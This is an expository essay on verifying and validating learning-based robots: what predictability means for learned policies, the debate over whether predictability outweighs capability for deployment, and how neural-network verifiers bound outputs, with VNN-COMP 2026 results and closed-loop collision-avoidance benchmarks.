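# Verification and validation of learning-based robots: what would make them predictable to engineers, regulators and operators

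## What verification, validation and predictability mean for a learned robot

A learned robot moves according to a policy, a function shaped by training on data, whereas an older robot follows rules that an engineer wrote. Before any robot works near people, its makers have to show that it is safe. They do this through verification, which checks the machine against its written specification, and validation, which tests whether the machine and the specification serve their purpose in the real world. Both practices matured on machines whose every motion an engineer could explain from the program. Engineers can't explain a learned policy's motions this way, so discussion of these robots keeps returning to predictability. One contested view is that predictability matters more than capability in determining how widely they can be deployed.

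### From programmed arms to learned policies

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robotics into three generations. Robots of the 1950s to the 1970s played back fixed motions and had no feedback from sensors. From the 1970s to the 2000s, cameras and force sensors let robots react to their surroundings, though only by following if-then rules. The generation that began in the 2010s plans, learns from experience and handles some situations that nobody programmed it for. Factories still use many arms from the first two generations. The program for one might tell it to move to point A, close the gripper and stop if the force exceeds 20 newtons. Anyone who can read that program can predict what the arm will do.

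A learned policy does the same job, usually with a neural network. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) defines a policy as a map from observations, the robot's own state and sometimes a task description to an action or a sequence of actions. The network computes this map through a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters, and there are two main ways to train.

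One method is imitation learning, in which people perform a task, often by steering the robot by remote control, while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. Training then adjusts the network's parameters until its output resembles the recorded movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists an older name for this, "programming by demonstration", which is slightly misleading because nobody writes a program.

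The other is reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error. An engineer writes a reward, a score for each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most of the trials run in a simulator because a real arm would damage itself and its surroundings while it was learning. Because the expected total is an average, a policy can score well and still occasionally cause serious harm. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each cup it delivers and loses 100 for each collision. A fast policy that delivers 120 cups an hour and hits someone once in ten hours averages 110 points an hour. A careful one that delivers 100 cups an hour and never hits anyone averages 100. Training will favour the fast policy because it scores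 higher on the reward the engineer wrote.

Most current work on general-purpose robots concerns vision-language-action models, large policies that take camera images and an instruction in words and output movements. Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November. Such models typically start from a network that already relates images to text, then learn movement from many demonstrations. One of the data sources for *CogACT2* (2026) holds 946,507 recorded episodes from a single type of robot, totaling 2,376 hours, or about nine seconds per episode.

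Models that generate movements from random noise can respond to the same camera image and instruction with different movements. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a policy with 552 billion parameters that works this way, using a common method called flow matching. In training, the method blends a short recorded movement A with random noise ε as (1 − τ)ε + τA, so that τ = 0 is pure noise and τ = 1 is the recorded movement. The network learns the direction from the noise to the movement, A − ε. In operation, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction in four steps to produce a "chunk" of 16 or 30 commands. On one benchmark, the robot carries out eight of its 16 commands before the model computes a new chunk.

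### Verification and validation, with a cup of tea

A robot that hands a cup of tea to a seated person might have a written requirement that its arm never exceeds 0.5 metres per second near a person. Engineers can verify this by defining "near" as within one metre, putting instruments on the arm, running it through many hand-overs and comparing the recorded speeds with the limit.

Deciding whether 0.5 metres per second is slow enough for a frail person of ninety takes validation, because measuring the arm doesn't show how it affects people. Validation needs evidence about what contact at that speed does to thin skin and brittle bones, and about whether the approaching arm startles people into spilling the tea. *Research status of elderly-care robots and safe human-robot interaction methods* lists psychological effects alongside physical contact among the harms to frail older people, and a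 cap on speed among the usual controls. A robot could pass verification by keeping to its cap and still fail validation because it frightens or bruises the people it serves.

In its systems engineering handbook, NASA distinguishes verification ("Was the end product realized right?") from validation ("Was the right end product realized?"). Verification tests check the product against the approved requirements. Technical staff run them in a controlled setting, where the cause of a failure is easier to find. Validation tests check the product against the description of how people will use it, so they need realistic conditions and typical users. For the tea robot, that means testing with residents of a care home, some of whom will reach for the cup too early.

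With a learned policy, even the verifiable half gets harder, because "near a person" assumes that the software can tell where the person is. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that it is unclear how to specify, precisely enough for a proof, that an image contains a car. Specifying that it contains a person under a blanket is just as hard. Many safety constraints concern only the robot's physical relation to its surroundings. For these, *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) proposes that engineers state the constraints on simple measurements, such as distances from a laser scanner, and leave images and language to a separate part of the network. The tea requirement would then be that the robot never exceeds 0.5 metres per second when the scanner measures anything within one metre. That is much easier to check, but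 it also makes the robot slow down near table legs, and somebody has to validate the new requirement. Other requirements cannot be stated this way. For example, no distance sensor can establish that the person in the chair has fallen asleep and should not receive a hot drink.

### Why tracing requirements to code fails

In conventional safety engineering, engineers list hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and write a requirement to counter it. They then trace every requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it and to the tests that check that part. In a programmed arm, the speed limit might take up three lines of code that compare the commanded speed with 0.5 and reduce it if necessary. A reviewer can read those lines, and a tester can try 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. If the limit drops to 0.3, engineers know which number to change and which tests to repeat. *An Overview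 of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* observes that such hand-built decision software is inflexible and laborious to produce, but that this labour lets engineers trace a feature of the program back to a user requirement.

A trained network breaks the chain at the code. The program that runs it is mostly multiplications and additions, and a safe policy and a dangerous one can use the same program and differ only in their parameters. None of ScaleVLA's 552 billion parameters stores the speed limit, and a reviewer could read them all without learning whether the policy has one. If the limit changes, the engineer must retrain the policy or enforce the new limit with a separate system.

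Ordinary components have a written functional specification, but the National Academies report argues that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples. Much of what the tea robot should do is therefore defined only by the demonstrators' recorded habits. If they tended to move at 0.7 metres per second, the policy will too, even if the requirements document specifies a different speed. If every demonstration involved an alert person sitting upright, the data don't show what to do when someone is slumped or asleep. This gap is hard for a reviewer to notice because nobody decided to leave that case out.

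Engineers cannot fill such gaps by testing every possible input. A controller that reads twenty on-off switches has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. But for a small colour image, 224 pixels on each side with 256 levels for each colour, the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are meaningless static, but the ones that a care home could produce are still far too many to list. Engineers must instead assume that an input lying between two training examples will get a response lying between theirs, which is not reliably true of networks. The National Academies report describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, so it would have done very well on photographs like those in its training set.

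The older discipline is still useful. Hazard analysis works for a learned robot much as it does for any other machine, and an engineer can still place a speed limiter, written in ordinary code, between the network and the motors. Tracing works for the limiter but fails for decisions the network makes alone, such as whether the hand in front of the gripper is ready to take the cup. Learned policies are appealing because they can make those decisions.

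For such decisions the National Academies report recommends specifying the data. Designers divide the robot's intended conditions of use into scenarios, and for each one state how much training data the component needs and how that data must vary. For the tea robot, it might vary in lighting, posture, type of cup, and which hand the person uses. A separate team then writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data, so that the designers' blind spots do not carry over into the tests. A reviewer can still trace each requirement, but the link is now statistical, leading to a set of examples and a measured error rate instead of a line of code that either limits the speed or does not. Aviation has gone furthest in confronting this mismatch. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing development standards suit machine learning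 and set out what a new standard would need. That standard is now in draft.

### Three things one might want to predict

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a United Nations study of military AI, Holland Michel (2020) describes predictability in plain terms: "AI should do what we expect it to do". For a robot, that expectation can be about its next action, its failure rate, or the limits beyond which it stops working. A robot can be predictable in one of these respects but not in another.

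Most people take predictability to mean that an observer can foresee the robot's next action. A learned robot can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and still be unpredictable in this sense. An engineer can make a flow-matching policy deterministic by fixing its starting noise, which helps with debugging because a failure will recur when the engineer replays the recorded input. Fixing the noise does little for the person in the chair. Outside a replay, a robot practically never receives the same input twice, since the light shifts or the sleeve is a different colour. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a small visual or physical deviation can lead these models to misinterpret the scene and then act unsafely. To foresee the movement, an observer would need the exact image in advance and a computer to run the network on it.

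A failure rate can be predictable even when individual failures are not, and insurers routinely handle risks of this kind. Suppose a policy with random noise in every movement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spilling the cup at each hand-over, independently of the others. Nobody can tell which hand-over will go wrong, but over 10,000 hand-overs the care home should expect about ten spills and will almost always see between four and sixteen.

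A failure rate applies only to a particular policy in a particular operational domain, meaning the stated conditions (places, tasks, people, weather, loads) in which the robot should work and for which its evidence holds. The National Academies report gives the example of a driving system designed only for freeways, by day and in good weather. The mix of cases inside the domain matters as much as the domain's limits. Say the tea robot fails in 0.1% of hand-overs to people who sit upright and 5% of those to people who recline. Two homes within the domain use the same software. In the first, 2% of hand-overs go to people who recline, and the robot fails about once in 500 attempts. In the second, the share is 40%, and it fails about once in 49, or about ten times as often.

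An average also hides which tasks fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study of software agents rather than robots, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They measure the difference by running each task many times, scoring it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the scores over tasks. Suppose two tea robots each carry equal numbers of mugs and glasses. One delivers every mug and drops every glass, while the other drops half of each. Both succeed half the time, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. The care home can avoid the first robot's failures by giving it only mugs.

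That remedy depends on knowing the robot's limits, and for current models these can lie close to the tested cases. *OGAM* (2026) reports tests of four vision-language-action policies. When the testers only reworded the instructions of existing benchmark tasks, the policies reached the original goals in 48–92% of episodes. The testers then systematically combined the actions and objects available in the scenes into new instructions, 24 of which were feasible. None of the policies completed any of the 24. This is a small set, but the drop in success rate is too large to attribute to chance, and the benchmark scores did not indicate that it would happen.

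Operators, regulators and engineers differ in which kind of prediction matters most to them. A care worker who steadies a resident's elbow while a robot arm approaches needs to foresee the arm's next movement, because she cannot judge when to pull the elbow back from a failure rate, however low. Regulators make decisions about whole fleets and cannot watch individual arms, so they look first at failure rates over a domain. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers first need to know the robot's limits, so that they can decide where to collect more data, where to hand control to a simpler system, and what to exclude from the domain.

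The regulator's rate depends on the engineer's limits, because a rate measured inside the domain means little once the robot has left it without anyone noticing. The software that detects such departures is often a learned component too, and it can make errors. According to the National Academies report, the software's validity depends on the assumption that the training data varied in all the important ways in which unfamiliar situations will differ, and engineers cannot check that assumption before deployment.

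## Arguments for and against predictability as the key milestone

Proponents argue that predictability decides how widely learned robots can spread, because people have to take responsibility for what the robots do. A robot that hands someone a cup of tea in a demonstration shows that the task is possible. Before a thousand care homes can use the robot, its manufacturer has to vouch for it, an insurer has to cover it, a regulator has to permit it and each home has to let it near residents. All of them will have to answer for spills and scalds, and none will agree to that without some idea of how often accidents will happen and in what circumstances. Proponents add that many robots already have enough skill for useful work. If so, their makers gain little by adding another skill, and the robots' use is limited mainly because nobody can foresee their failures well enough to accept responsibility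 for them.

### Who makes the argument

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) write in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that for people to use a robot, "they must be able to predict its behavior". In their example, a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes daily, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Demonstrations don't reveal how often a robot fails. Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts.

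Several others who make the argument have a commercial interest in it. Intertek, which sells testing and assurance, writes that "the real milestone isn't capability, it's confidence". Marino (2026), who runs a company developing a physics-based rival to neural networks, predicts in *Why AIC is the only path to certifiable robotics* that "Certification, not performance demonstrations, will determine real-world deployment". Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a similar argument from iMerit, a supplier of training data. Daniele Pucci, whose company is developing a humanoid with independent safety controls, contrasts average cleverness with worst-case safety in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). These interests don't make the argument wrong, but Marino names no robot that failed certification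 because it lacked transparency, and Intertek names no deployment that better assurance made possible.

The narrower point that buyers have little to rely on is better supported. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, traces the problem to safety frameworks that assume deterministic machines in controlled settings. A lag in standards is compatible with the milestone argument but doesn't show that the lag is what keeps robots out of care homes.

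### The "predictable AI" programme

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2023), an academic paper on AI in general, offers a more careful version. It treats predictability as how well someone can forecast whether a system's result will be valid, meaning correct, safe or otherwise acceptable, without having to forecast what the system will do. For a robot, this covers its failure rate and limits but mostly not its next action.

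In the simplest case, let v be 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it is not, and let p be a predictor's stated probability that v will be 1. The unpredictability of a system is then

Q = min E[(p − v)²],

the smallest average squared error that any predictor in a given family can achieve. The family has a limited budget of data and computing power, so a robot can be unpredictable to a care worker and fairly predictable to its manufacturer.

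Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two cars' on both, while the last two cars' failures show no simple pattern. If every trip either succeeds or fails, someone who knows only the average will predict a 0.625 chance of success each time, and the squared error will average 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. Someone who knows exactly which roads the car fails on can reduce the error to 0 and keep the car off those roads. The programme defines a system's "validity envelope" as the largest set of conditions in which expected performance stays above a chosen minimum and forecasting error stays below a chosen maximum. It is similar to an operational domain, except that measured forecasts set its boundary.

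The paper argues that predictability should take priority over performance. Because the six cars all perform equally well, they support only the weaker claim that the more predictable system is preferable, other things being equal. The stronger claim needs an example in which the system that performs worse is still the better choice. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) describe a car that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, and a rival that does better on average but fails at random. They judge the first car safer because a human can take over at night, whereas nobody knows when to take over from the rival.

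So far the programme has little evidence from robots. *PredictaBoard* tests language models on written questions. The closest case Zhou and colleagues report is a competition between simulated agents on navigation tasks. Forecasts that used only the average success rate of all agents had a squared error of 0.248. Using each agent's own average cut this to 0.176, and adding the reward's size, distance and position cut it to 0.154. These details of the task improved the forecasts less than the agent's own average did, but an engineer mapping a robot's limits needs to know how success depends on the situation.

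The measure also gives too little weight to rare, serious failures. A robot that spills one cup in 1,000 at random scores about 0.001, almost the same as a robot whose spills an expert could always foresee. Any very reliable robot therefore counts as predictable, even if its rare failures scald someone seriously and without warning. A version for robots would have to weight failures by the harm they cause.

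### People, averages and bad robots that fail on schedule

Licensing authorities let people drive after a short test, although no examiner can foresee what a new driver will do at a particular junction five years later, so asking more of robots looks like a double standard. The usual reply is that a short test works because the examiner already knows a lot about people. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) mentions an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Examiners don't check for that mistake in people, because people know that traffic lights don't hang in the sky. Thousands of robots may also run the same policy and fail in the same situations, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Sifakis and Harel think the public is becoming less forgiving of machines' failures than of people's, but I wouldn't base the argument on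 an attitude that is still changing.

The comparison with drivers does, however, count against the broadest version of the claim that predictability is the key milestone. Employers and insurers manage without predicting each action a person takes, so such detailed prediction can't be a general condition of deployment.

A low measured harm rate may be enough, even if individual actions are surprising. Self-driving fleets are the best-known test of this idea, but warehouses offer a simpler one. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) describes package sorters from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded. They drop a package a few times an hour, but have sorted more than 100 million in four years. At three drops an hour, a machine running round the clock would make 72 mistakes a day, not far short of the 100 that worry Rachman and colleagues. Dropped packages seldom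 hurt anyone, so warehouse operators need to know only the drop rate, which they can use to decide how many staff to have on hand.

Defenders of the milestone claim can argue that a dependable failure rate is itself a forecast. That is true, but it makes the claim nearly trivial, since any robot with a good safety record would then count as predictable. They have a stronger argument when failures injure people. Ambi could learn its failure rate by letting its robots drop parcels, but a care home needs an estimate of how often a robot will scald residents before deploying it, because measuring that rate in use would mean injuring them.

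Judging robots by predictability can also favour the worse machine, because a robot that drops every cup is perfectly predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues designed the scoring in *PredictaBoard* to exclude such cases. A predictor rejects the tasks on which it predicts failure. The score is the share of tasks that remain once the error rate among them falls below a set tolerance, such as 5%, so a system that always fails scores zero.

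Predictability doesn't help if nobody acts on the forecasts. Suppose one tea-serving robot in a care home spills the cup only when a resident is reclining, and does so every time, while another spills one cup in 100 at random. Out of 1,000 hand-overs, 100 are to reclining residents. If staff serve those 100 themselves, the predictable robot spills nothing. If the home is short of staff and lets the predictable robot serve everyone, it spills 100 cups, while the other would spill about ten. The case for the predictable robot depends on having someone who can step in, and on their time costing less than the spills.

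### Whether better robots will become predictable anyway

Capability and reliability might improve together, so that engineers would not need to work on assurance separately. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* gives an example from Russ Tedrake, whose team trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples. With more demonstrations, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers used to program by hand. If that trend continues far enough, failures would become too rare to need forecasting.

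Data from software agents suggest the opposite. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability rose moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on general research tasks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites research in which human forecasts of AI performance became less reliable as the systems became more capable.

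But part of the lag comes from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. Under their formula, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, a model that never completes the task scores 1. If a later model completes it nine times in ten, the score falls to 0.64, although any user would prefer the later model. Newer models did clearly improve in some aspects of reliability, giving more accurate estimates of their own confidence and breaking fewer rules. The results are a good reason to doubt that assurance follows automatically, but nobody has yet run a comparable study on robots.

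### Cost, hands and batteries

Cost and hardware may limit deployment more than unpredictability does. Blake (2026), in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, puts the manufacturing cost of an industrial humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000 and its running time at two to four hours, while shifts last eight to twelve. Newman emphasizes the limitations of robotic hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and although some companies have fitted thousands into a robotic fingertip, none has made them withstand heavy use. A robot that can't fasten a button won't be used to dress residents, even if its failure is predictable.

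Some of these obstacles involve predictability. Blake complains that robot hands regularly fail at grasping, which is partly a problem of reliability. Cost also depends on supervision. A $90,000 robot that lasts three years costs $30,000 a year, less than an attendant paid $40,000 a year who has to watch it constantly. If the robot's failures are foreseeable enough for one attendant to look after ten robots, supervision falls to $4,000 a year for each.

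Sales figures are weak evidence for either side. According to Rachman and colleagues, about 5 million industrial robots are in use, mostly single-purpose machines that repeat one task. These machines are highly predictable and well suited to easy, profitable work, so either quality could explain their success. About 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is 82,000. Robotics & Automation News cites a lower projection of more than 50,000 and notes that international safety standards for humanoids are still in development, so some buyers evidently aren't waiting for them. But shipment counts don't distinguish robots that work unsupervised near people from those that stand in laboratories.

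### Hybrid designs and end-to-end learning

Engineers who agree that failures should be foreseeable disagree about how to achieve this. Sifakis and Harel favour a hybrid in which neural networks interpret the sensor readings, and conventional software with an explicit model of the surroundings chooses goals and plans movements. Engineers could then prove that the collision-avoidance software is correct, assuming the networks are, which Sifakis and Harel call "relative verification". They think purely model-based engineering can't cope with open environments, and that end-to-end learning, in which one learned system does everything from sensing to movement, is "not likely to be accepted" because it precludes guarantees.

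Tedrake and Daniela Rus argued for the data-driven approach in a debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, which Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) later wrote up in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. Rus argued that models from physics work in controlled settings but fail entirely on tasks such as folding laundry. If Rus is right, a hybrid laundry robot would depend on a model that nobody can write. Leslie Kaelbling, arguing for models with Aude Billard and Frank Park, warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Rus and Tedrake also cited the history of ships and aeroplanes, which engineers built by trial and observation before they understood the principles. Early aeroplanes crashed often, so this precedent is less reassuring than it sounds.

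Goldberg, who moderated the debate, sees the disagreement as largely about timing. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. Goldberg expects end-to-end learning to win eventually, but until then recommends combining learning with conventional modules that engineers can test and repair separately, and letting the resulting robots collect data as they work.

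Neither side can easily claim Waymo's self-driving system, the most prominent success, as support. Sifakis and Harel list it among the end-to-end designs, whereas Goldberg reports hearing that it combines learning with conventional engineering.

The two sides disagree less about evidence than about design. Sifakis and Harel accept that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to validate a complete autonomous system, however it is designed. They object to treating a low accident rate per simulated mile as near-proof of safety, because some miles test the system much more than others. A hybrid robot therefore needs statistical evidence too. Its advantage is that engineers can guarantee a few limits and trace a failure to a module, but even this depends on perception, since a proven collision-avoidance module won't protect a resident whom the network doesn't detect.

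### Findings that would support or undermine the claim

If predictability is the key milestone, robots should be used more widely once their failures are easier to predict, even if they become no more capable. The clearest evidence would be a robot that insurers or customers refused, then accepted with its abilities unchanged once its maker could say where it would fail. Another test would be to compare two robots with similar prices and success rates. The one whose failures are easier to predict should be adopted faster.

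The claim that predictability is the key milestone would be weaker if deployments near people jumped after robot hands improved or prices fell, while the evidence about failures stayed the same. It would also be weaker if robots came into wide use because of low harm rates alone, even though neither their makers nor their operators could tell where the remaining failures would occur. If tests on physical robots showed that forecasts improve by themselves as policies become more capable, predictability might still be the milestone, but developers would reach it by pursuing capability.

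Buyers can also worry less about the robot's exact limits if a failure rate measured in one care home holds in the next hundred.

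## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

A failure rate measured in one care home may not hold in the next, because new residents and rooms give the robot inputs that nobody tested. A mathematical proof avoids this problem by covering every input in a stated set, including those no tester would think to try. An engineer gives a program called a neural-network verifier a trained network, a set of possible inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and the program searches for a proof that every one of those inputs leads to an acceptable output. A successful proof guarantees one limit on the robot's behaviour, but only for inputs in the stated set. Verifiers now do this routinely for small networks with a handful of inputs. For a robot that sees through a camera, even defining the set of inputs is hard.

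### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. A tiny network with one input and two ReLUs might compute

y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(2 − x).

Suppose x always lies between 1 and 2, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.6. Testing x = 1, 1.5 and 2 gives y = 1 each time, but these tests don't prove that y stays within the limit for the values in between.

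The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. Here x − 1 and 2 − x each lie between 0 and 1. ReLU changes neither range, so the method puts the sum between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the 1.6 limit, because the method treats the two terms as independent. In fact both depend on the same x, so one can reach 1 only when the other is 0.

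Splitting the input range recovers some of this information. For x between 1 and 1.5, x − 1 lies between 0 and 0.5 and 2 − x lies between 0.5 and 1, so y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half of the range gives the same bounds, so y always stays below 1.6, which completes the proof. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, computes bounds and, wherever they are inconclusive, splits the range and tries again. It can take many splits. With pieces of width w, the upper bound in this example is 1 + w, so proving that y never exceeds 1.001 takes 1,000 pieces. A network with six inputs that needed 1,000 pieces along each would need 10¹⁸ in all.

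Linear bound propagation avoids much of this work by carrying formulas in x instead of plain numbers. When x is between 1 and 2, neither ReLU receives a negative number, so the network's output y is (x − 1) + (2 − x). The x terms cancel, so the method finds that y is exactly 1 without any splitting.

The formulas are no longer exact when a ReLU's input z can be either negative or positive. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the leading verifier, trap the ReLU between two straight lines. If z runs from l (below zero) to u (above zero), then

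αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If x in the example runs from 0 to 3, both ReLU inputs run from −1 to 2. The upper lines add up to 2, which is the true maximum. If both lower lines use the same α, they add up to α(x − 1) + α(2 − x), or simply α. Choosing α = 0 shows only that y is at least 0, while α = 1 shows that it is at least 1, the true minimum. The verifier therefore adjusts these slopes to tighten the bounds, which is where the "alpha" in its name comes from.

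In a deep network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its bounding lines until only the inputs remain. Li and colleagues compare the computation this takes to one backward pass in training. The verifier splits the input region into pieces, usually along the input that most affects the bound, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier also searches for inputs that break the property. It reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that time ran out.

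Splitting inputs is infeasible for images. A colour image with 224 pixels on each side contains 150,528 numbers, and halving the range of each one once would create 2^150,528 pieces. Verifiers can instead split on a ReLU, treating its negative and positive inputs as separate cases, in each of which the ReLU is exactly linear. The number of cases can still double with every split. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method stays fast on every problem as networks grow.

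### What verifiers can solve in 2026

An annual competition tests the limits of these methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. The organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark (a group of related tasks) receives 100.

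The verifier α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It resolved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and no penalties, although its developers wrote it in two months using an AI coding tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726 points.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the benchmarks closest to robotics and on two image benchmarks that show how size and design affect the outcome.

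| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Certifies safety in simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stabilises a simplified drone | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognises indoor objects as a camera moves | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
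| Recognises traffic signs | 905,000–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The control benchmarks are essentially solved, but they are small. Some also favour particular tools. For example, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the drone benchmark, and only its tool and Vibecheck proved any of the properties. The transformer benchmark is harder than a random sample of images because its designers removed those that a basic method could easily certify.

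Work on VGG-16 seems to show that proofs can scale to large networks, but the properties checked are narrow. Each property is that the network still labels one photograph correctly after changes to its pixels, ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Proving this for a photograph of a dog does not show that the network recognises other dogs, or even the same dog from another angle.

Current robot policies can also be far larger. ScaleVLA has 552 billion parameters, 4,000 times as many as VGG-16. A verifier would have to follow all four of its flow matching steps and treat the starting noise as an additional input. If the noise follows a bell curve, as is usual, its values have no limit, so a proof over a bounded set would have to leave out rare extreme values.

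Size is only part of the difficulty. The small transformers have fewer parameters than the taxiing controller, yet 77 of their tasks remained unresolved. Transformers, the design behind most language and vision-language models, multiply computed values together, and straight lines approximate products poorly. For two numbers between −1 and 1, the standard lines allow the product to be anything from −1 to 1 even when both numbers are 0.

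### Rounding error and proofs that others can check

Verification algorithms mostly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but can still get different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. A network that stays within a limit in exact arithmetic might therefore slightly exceed it on the robot's computer.

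A verifier can protect its calculations from rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers also have to check the exact network that the robot will run. Manufacturers often store parameters with fewer digits to make a network faster, and the compressed network needs its own proof.

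Rounding makes it difficult to judge a competition between verification tools. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Two tools could therefore give contradictory answers and both be correct, because one could prove the original property while the other found a violation of the loosened version. In 2026 the inputs had to meet the conditions exactly. If the output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use its answer to penalise other tools.

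On one cruise-control benchmark with 50 tasks, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. So on at least one task, α,β-CROWN reported a proof that no violation exists and another tool reported a violation. None of the three received a penalty, probably because of the tolerance. A disagreement this close to the limit matters little if engineers leave a margin, for instance by proving a speed limit of 0.49 metres per second when the requirement is 0.5.

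Ordinary programming errors are a bigger worry. Outsiders can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no such check for a report of "no violation". On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may simply have a better method for these networks. But it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs, because they removed most tasks with known counterexamples.

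Test problems with known answers can catch some verifier errors. One benchmark hides counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and even α,β-CROWN received a penalty on it. It would be better if each verifier output a proof that a much simpler program could check. For the small network above, the proof could list the two halves of the input range and the calculation that bounds y by 1.5 on each. A proof for a large network might list millions of pieces, but checking them would be easier than finding them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, so for now a regulator who accepts a "no violation" result usually has to trust the verifier's code.

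### From a network to a moving robot

The aircraft networks in the table are versions of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, and their verification was an early success in the field. In 2017 researchers published ten properties to check on the 45 networks, which have 300 neurons each. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools resolved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task. The 47 violations they found are also useful, because engineers can see exactly which inputs lead to unwanted advice.

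Even a network that gives acceptable advice at every moment may not keep two aircraft apart, because each manoeuvre changes the network's next input. Proving that they stay apart requires analysing the network and the aircraft's motion together, as a closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for this called VerticalCAS. Each second, one of nine small networks advises a pilot to climb, descend or carry on, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The two aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The benchmark assumes that the other aircraft flies level, so a proof would not cover one that climbs.

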